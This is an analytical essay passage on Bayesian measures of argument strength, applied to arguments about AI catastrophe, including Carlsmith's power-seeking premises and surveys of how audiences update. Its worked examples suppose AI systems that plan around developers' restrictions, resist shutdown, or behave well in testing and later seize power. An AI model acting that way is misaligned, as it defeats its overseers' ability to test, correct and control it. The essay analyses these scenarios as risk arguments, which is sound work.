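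All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction the Bayesian account predicts. However, the question was about final conviction, so these ratings do not measure Bayes factors. A participant could give a high rating because the evidence was strong or because the listener already believed the claim. The small effect of initial belief may mean that participants mostly judged the evidence, or only that "fairly convinced" and "sort of believed" are not very different. To find out whether people can judge force separately, researchers would have to ask participants how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

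### Rival measures of support

Besides the Bayes factor, philosophers and statisticians have measured support by the posterior minus the prior and by the posterior divided by the prior. For one listener and one claim, all three measures rank arguments in the same order, because each gives a higher score to whichever argument produces the higher posterior. The rankings can differ when different people hear the arguments, as is usual when researchers compare a book with a talk or one survey with another.

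Suppose argument A has a Bayes factor of 10 and argument B has a factor of 4. A skeptic starts at 1% and an undecided listener at 50%.

| Argument and listener | Posterior | Posterior minus prior | Posterior divided by prior | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, skeptic | 9.2% | 8.2 points | 9.2 | 10 |
| A, undecided | 90.9% | 40.9 points | 1.8 | 10 |
| B, skeptic | 3.9% | 2.9 points | 3.9 | 4 |
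| B, undecided | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4 |

If the skeptic hears A and the undecided listener hears B, B looks stronger by subtraction (30 points against 8.2) and A looks stronger by division (9.2 against 1.6). If they swap arguments, A looks stronger by subtraction and B by division. The Bayes factor is higher for A in both cases, but a researcher who used either of the other measures could decide which argument won by choosing who heard it.

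Good objected to subtracting the old probability from the new one because this treats a move from 50% to 75% as equal to a move from 75% to certainty, which would take infinitely strong evidence. Dividing the new probability by the old one is also flawed, because someone who starts at 50% can at most double their probability, so even a proof would score only 2.

Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023) still defend division in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, arguing that it is simpler and less sensitive to some changes in the prior. They also reject using the size of a Bayes factor to measure the strength of evidence, because they doubt that there is a universal scale. In their view, strength depends on how firmly a person believes what the evidence supports after seeing it. By this standard, an argument that raises someone's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%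 is evidence for catastrophe, but not strong evidence, because they still hardly believe it will happen. This standard may suit a statistician reporting a single analysis, but it doesn't help in comparing arguments across audiences, because the same evidence would be strong for some listeners and weak for others.

*New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures* (Crupi, Chater and Tentori, 2013) identifies the assumptions that separate the two ratios. Both ratios satisfy the principle that, for a given claim, evidence that leads to a higher posterior gives more support. A second principle is that if two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the claim is true and when it is false, then learning one should not change how much the other supports the claim. Only the Bayes factor, or a measure that always ranks evidence in the same way, satisfies both principles.

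For example, two independent experiments with a factor of 4 each would take the undecided listener from 50% to 80% and then to 94%. Dividing posterior by prior gives the first experiment 1.6 and the second less than 1.2, though they are equally informative. Someone comparing how well a single result supports several claims may prefer a principle that leads to dividing posterior by prior. Crupi and colleagues take no position on whether there is one right measure. The Bayes factor seems the best of the three measures for comparing arguments about a single claim.

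### When the denial is a bundle of alternatives

In the die example, the Bayes factor is the same for everyone because each hypothesis fixes the probability of a 6, at 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair. Statisticians call such hypotheses simple. The denial of the catastrophe claim is not simple in this sense, because it covers futures that make different evidence probable, such as one in which AI systems are powerful and people keep control of them, and one in which AI progress stalls.

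When a claim covers several possibilities, the probability of the evidence is an average over them. If *C* is the catastrophe claim and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the ways for it to be false, then

Bayes factor = P(*E* | *C*) / [*w*₁P(*E* | *A*₁) + *w*₂P(*E* | *A*₂) + …]

Here P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of the evidence if *C* is true, and *w*₁ is the probability that a listener gives to *A*₁ if there is no catastrophe. The weights add up to 1. Al-Labadi and colleagues give a general version of this formula, in which the weights come from the prior. The formula no longer contains the listener's starting probability for catastrophe, but it still contains the rest of their prior.

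Suppose testers report that an AI system is making long-term plans to get around its developers' restrictions. Two listeners agree on how probable such a report is in three cases, the last two of which involve no catastrophe. If a catastrophe is coming, the probability is 0.8. If AI becomes strategic but correctable, meaning that systems make such plans but people can fix those systems, it is 0.5. If AI never becomes strategic, it is 0.05, since the report would have to be a fluke or a misreading.

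The listeners differ in which harmless future they expect. An optimist about control thinks that, if there is no catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that AI will be strategic but correctable. For this listener, the probability of the report given no catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.455, so the Bayes factor is 0.8/0.455, or about 1.8. A doubter about AI gives that future a 10% chance, so the probability of the report given no catastrophe is 0.095 and the Bayes factor is about 8.4.

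If both start with a 15% prior for catastrophe, the optimist ends at 24% and the doubter at 60%. They agree on what evidence to expect in each possible future, but they differ by nearly seven decibans (Turing's unit) on how strongly the report supports catastrophe. The doubter moves more because the report nearly rules out the harmless future the doubter had expected.

The bundle also affects how evidence combines. Suppose a second report arrives, with the same probabilities as the first and independent of it in each of the three futures. The first report has already raised the strategic but correctable future's share of the doubter's denial from 10% to 53%, so the second has a Bayes factor of about 2.8 instead of 8.4, and a third would have one of about 1.7. The combined factor for the first two reports is therefore about 23, not the 71 that squaring 8.4 would give.

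Good acknowledged that simply adding weights of evidence usually requires both the claim and its denial to be simple hypotheses, and he credited Herman Rubin with reminding him of this after his lecture. The independence that makes Bayes factors easy to combine can hold given each possible future but fail given only "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe", because each of these covers many futures.

The catastrophe claim, too, covers several scenarios. AI Impacts' list includes both AI systems that take control and people who use AI to develop other dangerous technologies. Someone who mostly fears misuse by people might give the report a probability of 0.5 if a catastrophe is coming. If they accepted the optimist's figure of 0.455 for the case where no catastrophe is coming, their Bayes factor would be only 1.1.

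### Arguments that share premises

A listener who hears several arguments can multiply their Bayes factors, or add up their bits, to get a total only if each argument supplies something that the others do not. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that its ten arguments often do not rely on independent evidence, and that some describe the same route to catastrophe using different concepts.

Three of the arguments depend on AI becoming much more capable than humans. In the argument from competent non-aligned agents, AI systems could not gain power without this advantage. According to the "second species" argument, humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with greater abilities would dominate humans. In the argument from "loss of control via inferiority", people will hand over most decisions to AI systems because the systems will decide better than people do.

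Suppose a listener thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will far surpass humans if a catastrophe is coming, and a 30% chance if not. Becoming certain of this premise would multiply their odds of catastrophe by 3. If each of the three arguments would convince them of it on its own, each has a factor of 3 when heard alone. The three together also have a factor of 3, because once the first has convinced the listener, the other two can't add anything through this premise. A prior of 15% therefore rises to 35%, whereas multiplying the three factors would give 27 and a posterior of 83%. More arguments for the premise wouldn't raise the total above 3 unless they affected the probability of catastrophe in some other way. The actual arguments do have other steps, so the total might be somewhat higher, but there is no reason to expect 27.

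This problem came up when AI Impacts posted its list on LessWrong and invited votes on whether each argument was compelling. One reader wanted to give numerical answers instead, and another said that these would have to be in odds. The first reader, however, had meant the probability of catastrophe a person would hold if they had seen only that argument. That reader did not want to ask for likelihood ratios, because the ratios of the different arguments "are not conditionally independent".

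The objection is sound, but the proposed alternative brings the prior back in, because a person's probability after seeing one argument depends on their probability before seeing it.

Zoellner considered most of the weak arguments to be rephrasings of a single thought, that AGI will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things, so he gave them one bit "collectively". This is a reasonable way to avoid counting a premise twice. But he wrote that the extra bit took him from 13% to 30%. One bit doubles the odds, which would take him only to 23%. He may have mistaken odds for a probability, since the doubled odds are 26 to 87, or about 0.30. Getting to 30% would take about one and a half bits.

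His starting point of 13% was a market estimate, and people who bet on AI catastrophe have presumably heard that powerful systems can be unpredictable. If the estimate already reflects the arguments, adding another bit for them counts them twice. He knew this, and presented the higher figure as what he would believe even if no bettor had heard the argument.

The replies contain the same mistake in other forms. One commenter offered dozens of independent ways for AI to cause a mass extinction, each with a chance of around 10%, and concluded that the chance of at least one happening was more than 99%. That figure requires at least 44 independent ways, but a reliable method of controlling AI would remove many of these dangers together. Zoellner responded that he could equally well list dozens of ways for AI to prevent an extinction.

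He made the opposite error himself when he answered a long argument by supposing that it had ten steps, each 75% likely to be true, and multiplying to get about 5%. The person he was answering objected that the argument didn't need every step, because some were alternatives to each other. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* similarly criticises a blogger for dividing the case for catastrophe into five stages and multiplying their probabilities, which gives only one in three even if every stage has an 80% chance of going wrong. Multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have gone wrong. But someone who learned that the first stage had gone wrong might reasonably raise the others to 95%, which would give 65% overall. Ignoring dependence, which makes a collection of separate arguments look too strong, therefore makes a chain of steps look too weak.

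To combine dependent arguments correctly, a listener can judge each one in light of those already heard. Good recommends splitting evidence into pieces, estimating the factor for each new piece given the earlier ones, and checking the result by imagining that the pieces had arrived in a different order. The product of these factors is the Bayes factor of the whole group for that listener, and it is the same in any order, but the factor for each argument depends on which others the listener has already heard. In the example above, whichever argument comes first gets a factor of 3 and the others get 1.

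### A separate factor for each alternative

A defender of the Bayes factor can reply that the optimist and the doubter never disagreed about the evidence, since they agreed on the probability of the report in each of the three futures. Listeners could therefore compare catastrophe with one alternative at a time. Good's notation already allows this, since it includes the weight of evidence for one hypothesis as compared with another. Both listeners accept that the report favors catastrophe by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, over a strategic but correctable future, and by a factor of 0.8/0.05, or 16, over a future in which AI never becomes strategic.

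This restores a common measure, but it gives each argument a list of factors instead of one. Suppose a second piece of evidence is that AI companies often skip safety tests. Both listeners give it a probability of 0.8 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.3 in either harmless future.

| Evidence | Factor against "strategic but correctable" | Factor against "never strategic" | Bayes factor for the optimist | Bayes factor for the doubter |
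|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system plans around restrictions | 1.6 | 16 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Companies skip safety tests | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The optimist should find the news about safety tests stronger than the report about planning, and the doubter should rank them the other way. This is a problem for Hahn and Oaksford's claim that people who differ only in their priors can agree on the relative strength of arguments. The claim is true if "priors" means only the starting probability of catastrophe. These two listeners agree on that probability and on every conditional probability, but they rank the evidence differently because they have different priors about what happens if there is no catastrophe.

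Some comparisons hold for every listener. If one piece of evidence has a higher Bayes factor than another against every alternative, its overall Bayes factor will also be higher, however a listener weights the alternatives. A finding with factors of 3 and 20 would be stronger evidence than the report about planning, whether the listener is the optimist, the doubter or anyone else who accepts those numbers. When each piece of evidence has the higher factor against a different alternative, we can still say which alternative each one counts against most, and so which listeners' views it should change.

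How useful this is depends on whether the alternatives are detailed enough. "Strategic but correctable" covers several cases, as people might keep control because training works well, governments intervene, or the systems are not very capable. The report could have a different probability in each case. Dividing the category further would remove some disagreement, but listeners would have to make more judgments about situations nobody has seen. It may help that they need only estimate ratios. In legal cases, Good thought it must be easier to judge the ratio of the evidence's probability under guilt to its probability under innocence than to judge each probability separately, because both are usually very small.

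More detail will not always produce agreement. The two listeners in the first section gave different probabilities for resistance to shutdown if the catastrophe claim is true. They may have had different catastrophes in mind, and listing those separately could bring their figures together. They may also disagree about how a dangerous system would behave in a test, and some people read the same result in opposite directions. A separate factor for each alternative would at least show where they disagree. Using separate factors also assumes that the argument reports something whose probability the listeners can estimate, but some arguments only point out a consequence of what the listeners already know.

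## Arguments that bring no new evidence

The standard argument about competent non-aligned agents contains no observations. Someone who presents it only asks listeners to combine claims that many of them already half accept, so there is no obvious evidence for calculating a Bayes factor. But people sometimes change their minds when they hear such arguments, and it would be odd to call all of them irrational.

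### Why an ideal reasoner would learn nothing

Under the rules of probability, a statement that is true by logic alone must have a probability of 1. If one statement entails another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is, the second must also be at least as probable as the first. A person whose credences obey these rules has in effect already noticed every logical consequence of everything they believe. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

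Let *T* be the statement that a given argument's premises entail its conclusion. If *T* is true, it is true by logic, so an ideal reasoner gives it a probability of 1 whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Its Bayes factor is therefore 1, and pointing it out should not change the reasoner's probability of catastrophe. By this standard, neither a valid argument without new evidence nor the proof of a difficult theorem has any strength.

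*Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022), which applies Bayesian ideas to mathematics, reports that there is no agreed solution. It also mentions the related "problem of old evidence", which the philosopher Clark Glymour described in 1980. Evidence that a person already knows has a probability of 1 for them, so its Bayes factor is also 1, even if they have only just realised what it implies. This problem affects the "second species" argument, for instance, because everyone who hears it already knew that humans dominate other animals.

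Real listeners are not ideal, and theorists have long tried to describe how such people should learn from reasoning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) lists Good among the earlier writers on the subject and presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical facts. The algorithm's updates are hard to interpret, however, so it offers little help in working out how much one argument should change one person's beliefs. Three other proposals give clearer answers, but each defines argument strength differently.

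### Learning that the premises entail the conclusion

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed a reasoner who knows all the simplest logical truths, such as "A or not A", but can be unsure whether one statement follows from another in less obvious ways. For this reasoner, *T* can have a probability below 1, and learning *T* can have a Bayes factor other than 1.

A listener might give an argument's premises a 30% chance of all being true and, independently, give the argument a 50% chance of being valid. If the premises are true and the argument is valid, catastrophe is certain. If the premises are true but the argument has a gap, the listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and if any premise is false, at 5%. Before checking the argument, the listener's credence in catastrophe is 21.5%. It rises to 33.5% if they find the argument valid and falls to 9.5% if they find a gap. Finding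 it valid has a Bayes factor of about 1.8 in favor of catastrophe.

On Garber's account, an argument is strong for people who had not yet worked it out. A listener who held the same opinions about the premises but already knew the argument was valid would start at 33.5% and stay there. The experts at the Harvard event may have been in this position.

Few arguments about AI are strict proofs, so a version that covers looser connections would be more useful. *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Hartmann and Fitelson, 2015) offers one, in which listeners learn that a hypothesis would adequately explain something they already know. The result holds only for listeners whose existing judgments meet certain conditions. For example, they must find the hypothesis more credible if it alone explains the evidence than if only a rival does.

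Other philosophers doubt that this works. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that no approach of Garber's kind can solve the problem of old evidence and that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a solution. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* calls Hartmann and Fitelson's version, and a similar one by Jan Sprenger, "either unsound or under-motivated". Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, suggest instead that a hypothesis gains support when people become more confident that nothing else explains the known evidence. If they are right, anyone citing an AI system's past misbehaviour in support of the catastrophe claim should put more effort into ruling out harmless explanations and less into showing that the claim fits the facts.

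### Becoming aware of a new possibility

Sometimes an argument describes a possibility that the listener has never thought of. Suppose a listener has imagined only two futures, one in which AI remains a tool (80%) and one in which AI progress stalls (20%). A speaker then describes a third, in which AI systems behave well during testing so that they will be released, and later seize power. The listener had not assigned this future any probability, not even zero, so there are no prior odds for a Bayes factor to multiply.

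In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called "reverse Bayesianism", under which a person who becomes aware of new possibilities should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose a listener gives two futures probabilities of 80% and 20%, and an argument then makes the listener aware of a third. If the listener gives the third future 10%, the other two fall to 72% and 18%. If the listener gives it 40%, they fall to 48% and 12%. Both answers preserve the ratio of 4 to 1, so the rule does not favour either of them.

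The strength of the argument is then the credence the hearer decides to give the new possibility, which may depend on little more than how plausible it sounds. The argument has no force for anyone who had already thought of the possibility. Optimists can use the same kind of argument. A worried listener who has never considered that people could use well-behaved AI systems to stop rogue ones may become less worried on hearing the idea.

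Even the fixed ratio is questionable. If systems can fake good behavior, good test results are weaker evidence that AI is a mere tool, and the listener might reasonably lower the 80% proportionally more than the 20%. A cautious listener may also have reserved some credence for futures they had not imagined. They could then assign part of that reserve to the new possibility and leave everything else almost unchanged.

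### Treating the argument as testimony

A listener can also treat the argument itself as an observation. For example, a researcher might spend months looking for flaws in the case for catastrophe and report that it holds up. If the listener thinks such a report had a 90% chance of appearing given a coming catastrophe and a 60% chance otherwise, the Bayes factor is 1.5, which would raise a prior of 15% to 21%. If the report came from a committed campaigner who would have written it in either case, the factor would be 1.

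People take the source of a premise into account when they judge an argument. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, describe an experiment by Stevenson and Over in which participants judged inferences from the unlikely premise that Bill will recover quickly if he has typhoid. Participants accepted the inferences more readily when the premise came from a professor of medicine than from a first-year medical student.

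Treating arguments as testimony fits easily into Bayes' theorem, but it makes an argument's strength depend on the author as well as the reasoning. Two essays with identical words would differ in strength if the reader trusted one author more. It also matters whether the author comes from a group selected for its views. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warns that the people with whom he most often discusses these issues are "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and that he is too. A reader who discounts his testimony for this reason can still check each step of his argument.

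### What validity guarantees

The conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as probable as all its premises being true together. If an argument has four premises, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, its conclusion is at least 41% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That minimum falls to 0.8% if each premise is only 30% likely.

The conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is much lower if the listener gives each of four premises 80% without the condition "given the earlier ones", because the premises might then fail in different circumstances. Eva and Hartmann cite the logician Ernest Adams's rule that the doubt about the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. Four doubts of 20% add up to 80%, so the guaranteed minimum is only 20%. If each premise has a probability of 30%, the doubts add up to more than 100% and there is no guaranteed minimum.

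These minimums apply to what a person believes at one time. Eva and Hartmann ask how beliefs should change, and argue that "argumentation is learning". A speaker gives evidence for the premises, perhaps from a source that the listener only partly trusts, and the listener adjusts their other beliefs as little as possible. Eva and Hartmann measure the strength of the argument by the resulting rise in the probability of the conclusion. They prove that, under a standard rule for uncertain evidence, support for the premises of a valid argument never lowers the probability of its conclusion, although it can do so for most invalid arguments.

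How much an argument raises the probability of its conclusion still depends on the listener. Suppose a speaker raises the joint probability of the premises from 10% to 41% for two people. The first thinks a catastrophe would be only 5% likely if the premises were not all true, so their probability of catastrophe rises from 14.5% to 44%. The second sees many more routes to catastrophe and thinks it would be 60% likely even then, so theirs rises from 64% to 76%. The Bayes factors are about 4.6 and 1.8, though both people accept the same logic and now hold the premises with the same confidence. Eva and Hartmann accept this consequence, writing that nobody can calculate an argument's strength without specifying the listener's prior and the new evidence.

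Their guarantee also has an exception for premises of the form "if A, then B". Suppose a listener gives an international AI treaty a 10% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% with a treaty and 60% without one, which makes 56% overall. A speaker argues that there will be a treaty and that, if there is one, a catastrophe will happen anyway. The listener becomes certain of the treaty but only partly accepts the second premise, raising the chance of catastrophe with a treaty from 20% to 40%. The argument is valid and the listener now finds both premises more credible, but their credence in catastrophe has fallen from 56% to 40%.

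Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Confirmation, Coherence and the Strength of Arguments*, object to measuring an argument's strength only by the change in the conclusion's probability, because this ignores how well the premises fit together. In one example, heavy snow and icy streets make it 81% likely that people will need extra time to get to work. Heavy snow and ice-free streets make it equally likely, though the two rarely occur together. A measure based only on the conclusion rates these arguments as equally strong. Hartmann and Trpin's measure, which runs from −1 to 1 and also accounts for how well the statements fit together, gives the first argument 0.98 and the second −0.77. This could help in comparing long arguments about AI whose premises make each other less likely. But the measure uses the listener's own probabilities, so two listeners could still score the same argument differently.

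### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

A listener might give the catastrophe claim a probability of 0.1% but, when asked about its four premises one at a time, give each 80%. If a speaker then shows that the premises entail the claim, the listener's credences are inconsistent, because the conclusion can't be less probable than the 41% they have given the premises together. They could raise the conclusion to 41%, or keep it at 0.1% and lower the premises, either by cutting all four equally to about 18% or by cutting just one to 0.2%. They could also adjust both, for example by putting the conclusion at 5% and each premise at about 47%.

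All of these responses are consistent with the argument's validity. One way to choose among them is to take the listener's original credences, remove the combination that the speaker has shown to be impossible (true premises and no catastrophe), and scale up what is left. Here this favours the skeptic. The impossible combination held at least 40.9% of the listener's credence, and removing it raises the probability of the conclusion only from 0.1% to about 0.17%, while the joint probability of the premises falls from 41% to 0.17% or less.

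That calculation is reasonable if the 0.1% was a considered judgment that already allowed for the premises being true. It is much less convincing if the listener had never connected the premises to the catastrophe claim. Someone who knows a great deal about how companies train AI systems, but dismissed the claim because it sounds like science fiction, has more reason to give up the 0.1%. Someone who has studied the long record of failed predictions of doom, but answered 80% to four unfamiliar questions out of politeness, has more reason to give up the premises. We would need to know where the listener's numbers came from to say which response is right.

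### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is a real argument of this form. It concerns one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with flawed objectives take power from humans by 2070. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
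| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
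| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that do not fit every premise. He called the numbers unstable. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

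In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. A rise from 5.1% to 10% requires a Bayes factor of about 2, or one bit. Becoming certain of the first premise would have raised the estimate to only 7.9%. Raising either the third or the fifth from 40% to 78% would have brought it to 10%, but so would much smaller increases across the first five premises, with two going from 65% to 74%, one from 80% to 91%, and two from 40% to 46%. A reader who sees only the new total can't tell whether he changed his mind about one important question or became slightly more pessimistic about everything.

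Carlsmith's list of premises is useful even to people who disagree with him. One reader may think the technology is further off and lower the probability of the first premise, while another may trust governments to react after early accidents and lower the probability of the fourth. Both might reach an overall estimate of 2%, but it would take quite different arguments to change their minds. Carlsmith hoped for productive debate more than he wanted to defend a particular number.

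### Should long chains of reasoning count for less?

Many skeptics reasonably distrust multi-step theories about the future, since each added detail can make a story more vivid and convincing while making it less probable. Carlsmith shares some of this distrust. His own scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such scenarios are generally wrong, often for reasons nobody discussing them had considered.

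But multiplying probabilities can also make a conclusion look less likely than it is, a mistake the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith warns that people may underrate how closely the premises are connected and may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises pushes the total down. If six premises each deserve 98%, the product is 89%, but a cautious person who gives each one 85% gets 38%. The conclusion may also be true even if some of the premises are false, so the product is only a minimum for its probability.

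To guard against the effect of the number of premises, Carlsmith regrouped his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not think this proved much, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Shorter arguments can also hide how many things have to happen, as he points out, so showing that long arguments bias estimates does not show that short ones give better estimates.

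Discounting arguments just because they have many steps would also favor whichever side can make the other list its steps. A pessimist could say that humanity will survive only if six safeguards all work, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the chance of survival is 26%. An optimist can object that some of the safeguards would be enough without the others, and pessimists make the same objection to lists of premises for catastrophe. It is more useful to ask whether the conclusion needs every step than to count the steps.

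A further discount is reasonable if a step may contain an unnoticed mistake. If each of six inferences has an independent 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 26%. However, a flawed argument should leave its hearer at their prior, not at zero. Someone whose prior is 5%, and who would move to 20% if the reasoning were sound, should therefore end at about 16%. The skeptic is right that long arguments deserve extra suspicion, but in this case it reduces the increase only from 15 percentage points to about 11.

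### Which premises people dispute

People can still reject the premises of a valid argument, and it matters which ones they reject. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines this using episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. The models also filled in unstated premises that the arguments needed, and sorted premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

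This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as true conflicts. They then searched the conflicting pairs for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences.

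| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements were about definitions. Speakers on opposite sides disagreed mostly about what AI will do and what would follow from it, and seldom about whether the outcome would be bad. But values accounted for a larger share of the disagreements in a smaller set of conclusions about AI and human relationships.

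Two doctoral students checked the extraction by reading 200 chains of reasoning from thirty summaries, and they accepted 196 without reservation. With an earlier version of the extraction, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. But the students did not check how the models had paired the conclusions or classified the disagreements, and the percentages in the table depend on both. The thousands of pairs also come from fewer than two hundred conclusions, so a single conclusion can appear in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error, and causes and forecasts remained clearly over-represented.

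Guests may also leave their values unstated. The models inferred 42.5% of the value premises, so the analysis covers some unstated values, but a model can miss a conflict that neither speaker hints at. Podcast guests are also not typical of the public, who may care more about who benefits from AI or who gets to decide.

Pessimistic conclusions in the podcast rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. The higher count does not make them less probable, because some premises belong to separate arguments for the same conclusion. Yann LeCun, whose estimate of the risk is among the lowest on record, has three separate arguments that catastrophic risks are manageable, and rejecting one would not undermine the other two.

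Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 99.9%. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the countermeasures people have found for past technologies are any guide to a failure that allows no second chance. LeCun could therefore accept every inference in Yampolskiy's argument and still consistently reject its conclusion. To change his mind, Yampolskiy would have to give him a reason to expect sudden progress, or failures that nobody could recover from.

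## How different audiences responded to the same arguments

Comparing LeCun's and Yampolskiy's statements can show where they disagree, but to learn what would change someone's mind, researchers have to put the same argument to different people and ask for their views before and after. Several teams have done this with arguments about AI catastrophe, testing a lecture audience, members of the public and AI experts.

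### An hour at Harvard

About 180 people came to the Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions for 13. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The mean estimate of the risk among those 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose among seven ranges, so the median could only stay the same or move to another range.

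Most people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it, and the direction depended on how much they said they had known about the topic.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
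| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These averages are less precise than they look, because Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, and midpoints in the middle of the scale are 20 points apart. Nine of the fifteen people who knew a little raised their answers, so the group's average rise of 12 points means those nine rose by about 20 points each, or one range. The experts' average change of −4 could come from two people who each picked the next range down.

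Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall change. This Bayes factor supports the claim that the audience tended to move upwards. It compares the probability of a 29 to 6 split if that is the true proportion with its probability if people who change their answers are equally likely to move up or down. It does not measure how much evidence the talk gave for catastrophe, since a very misleading talk could produce the same ratio.

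The study had no control group of people who answered both surveys without attending the event, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering twice or wanting to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may include some who left early because they were unconvinced. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. The paper's limitations section discusses the self-selected audience but not the missing control group or Soares's role as both speaker and researcher.

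### A starting estimate and the arguments already in it

The first section suggested that experts didn't change their estimates because those estimates already took the argument into account. The Harvard results complicate this explanation. People with different levels of familiarity with the topic began with similar estimates, but afterwards those who knew more tended to give lower estimates than those who knew less. If the newcomers had differed from the experts only in not knowing the argument, they should have started with lower estimates and finished with similar ones.

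The two groups may have had different views before either heard the argument. Suppose the argument has a Bayes factor of 4 for everyone. An expert who was at 20% before first hearing it years ago is now at 50%. A newcomer who has never heard it may also be at 50%, perhaps because of a general distrust of technology companies. A survey before the talk would show the same estimate for both. The talk takes the newcomer to 80% and leaves the expert at 50%. They were also 30 points apart before either had heard the argument, but the survey did not show this because the expert had already updated on it.

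The experts may also have known more of the counterarguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the ones Kestin raised, such as the claim that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human text. In that case, some newcomers' concern might fall again as they learn more. The survey can't settle this because it measured how much people had heard about arguments that AI is an existential risk, but not about arguments that it isn't.

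It also asked this question only after the event. Someone who had just heard many new ideas might rate their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand. That alone would produce some link between low familiarity and a large shift. A better design would ask about previous exposure first, with a checklist of specific arguments on both sides.

Starting estimates did not predict who moved, but they may still have made a difference. A Bayes factor of 1.6, which would explain a 12-point rise from 50%, would take a person at 50% to 62% and a person at 30% to 41%, and both would choose a higher range. But it would take someone at 12.5% only to 19%, and someone at 70% to 79%, and neither would change their answer. So we should expect most changes in the middle of the scale. Kestin and Soares mostly looked for relationships with rank correlations, which detect a steady rise or fall and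 can miss a pattern where people in the middle move and those at both ends don't. If they did so here too, their result suggests only that worried people were not much easier to move than unworried ones.

### Ten arguments and one about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of the US public in 2024, with about 570 respondents in total and 500 in the largest. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument from AI Impacts' list, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy" and did not check the analysis carefully.

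In the largest poll, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. 20% of respondents raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. If those who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, a gap this large would still appear about one time in fifteen. It is also odd that so many people lowered their estimates after reading an argument that AI is dangerous. Some may have found the argument so weak that it reassured them, but many had probably just forgotten or reconsidered their first number.

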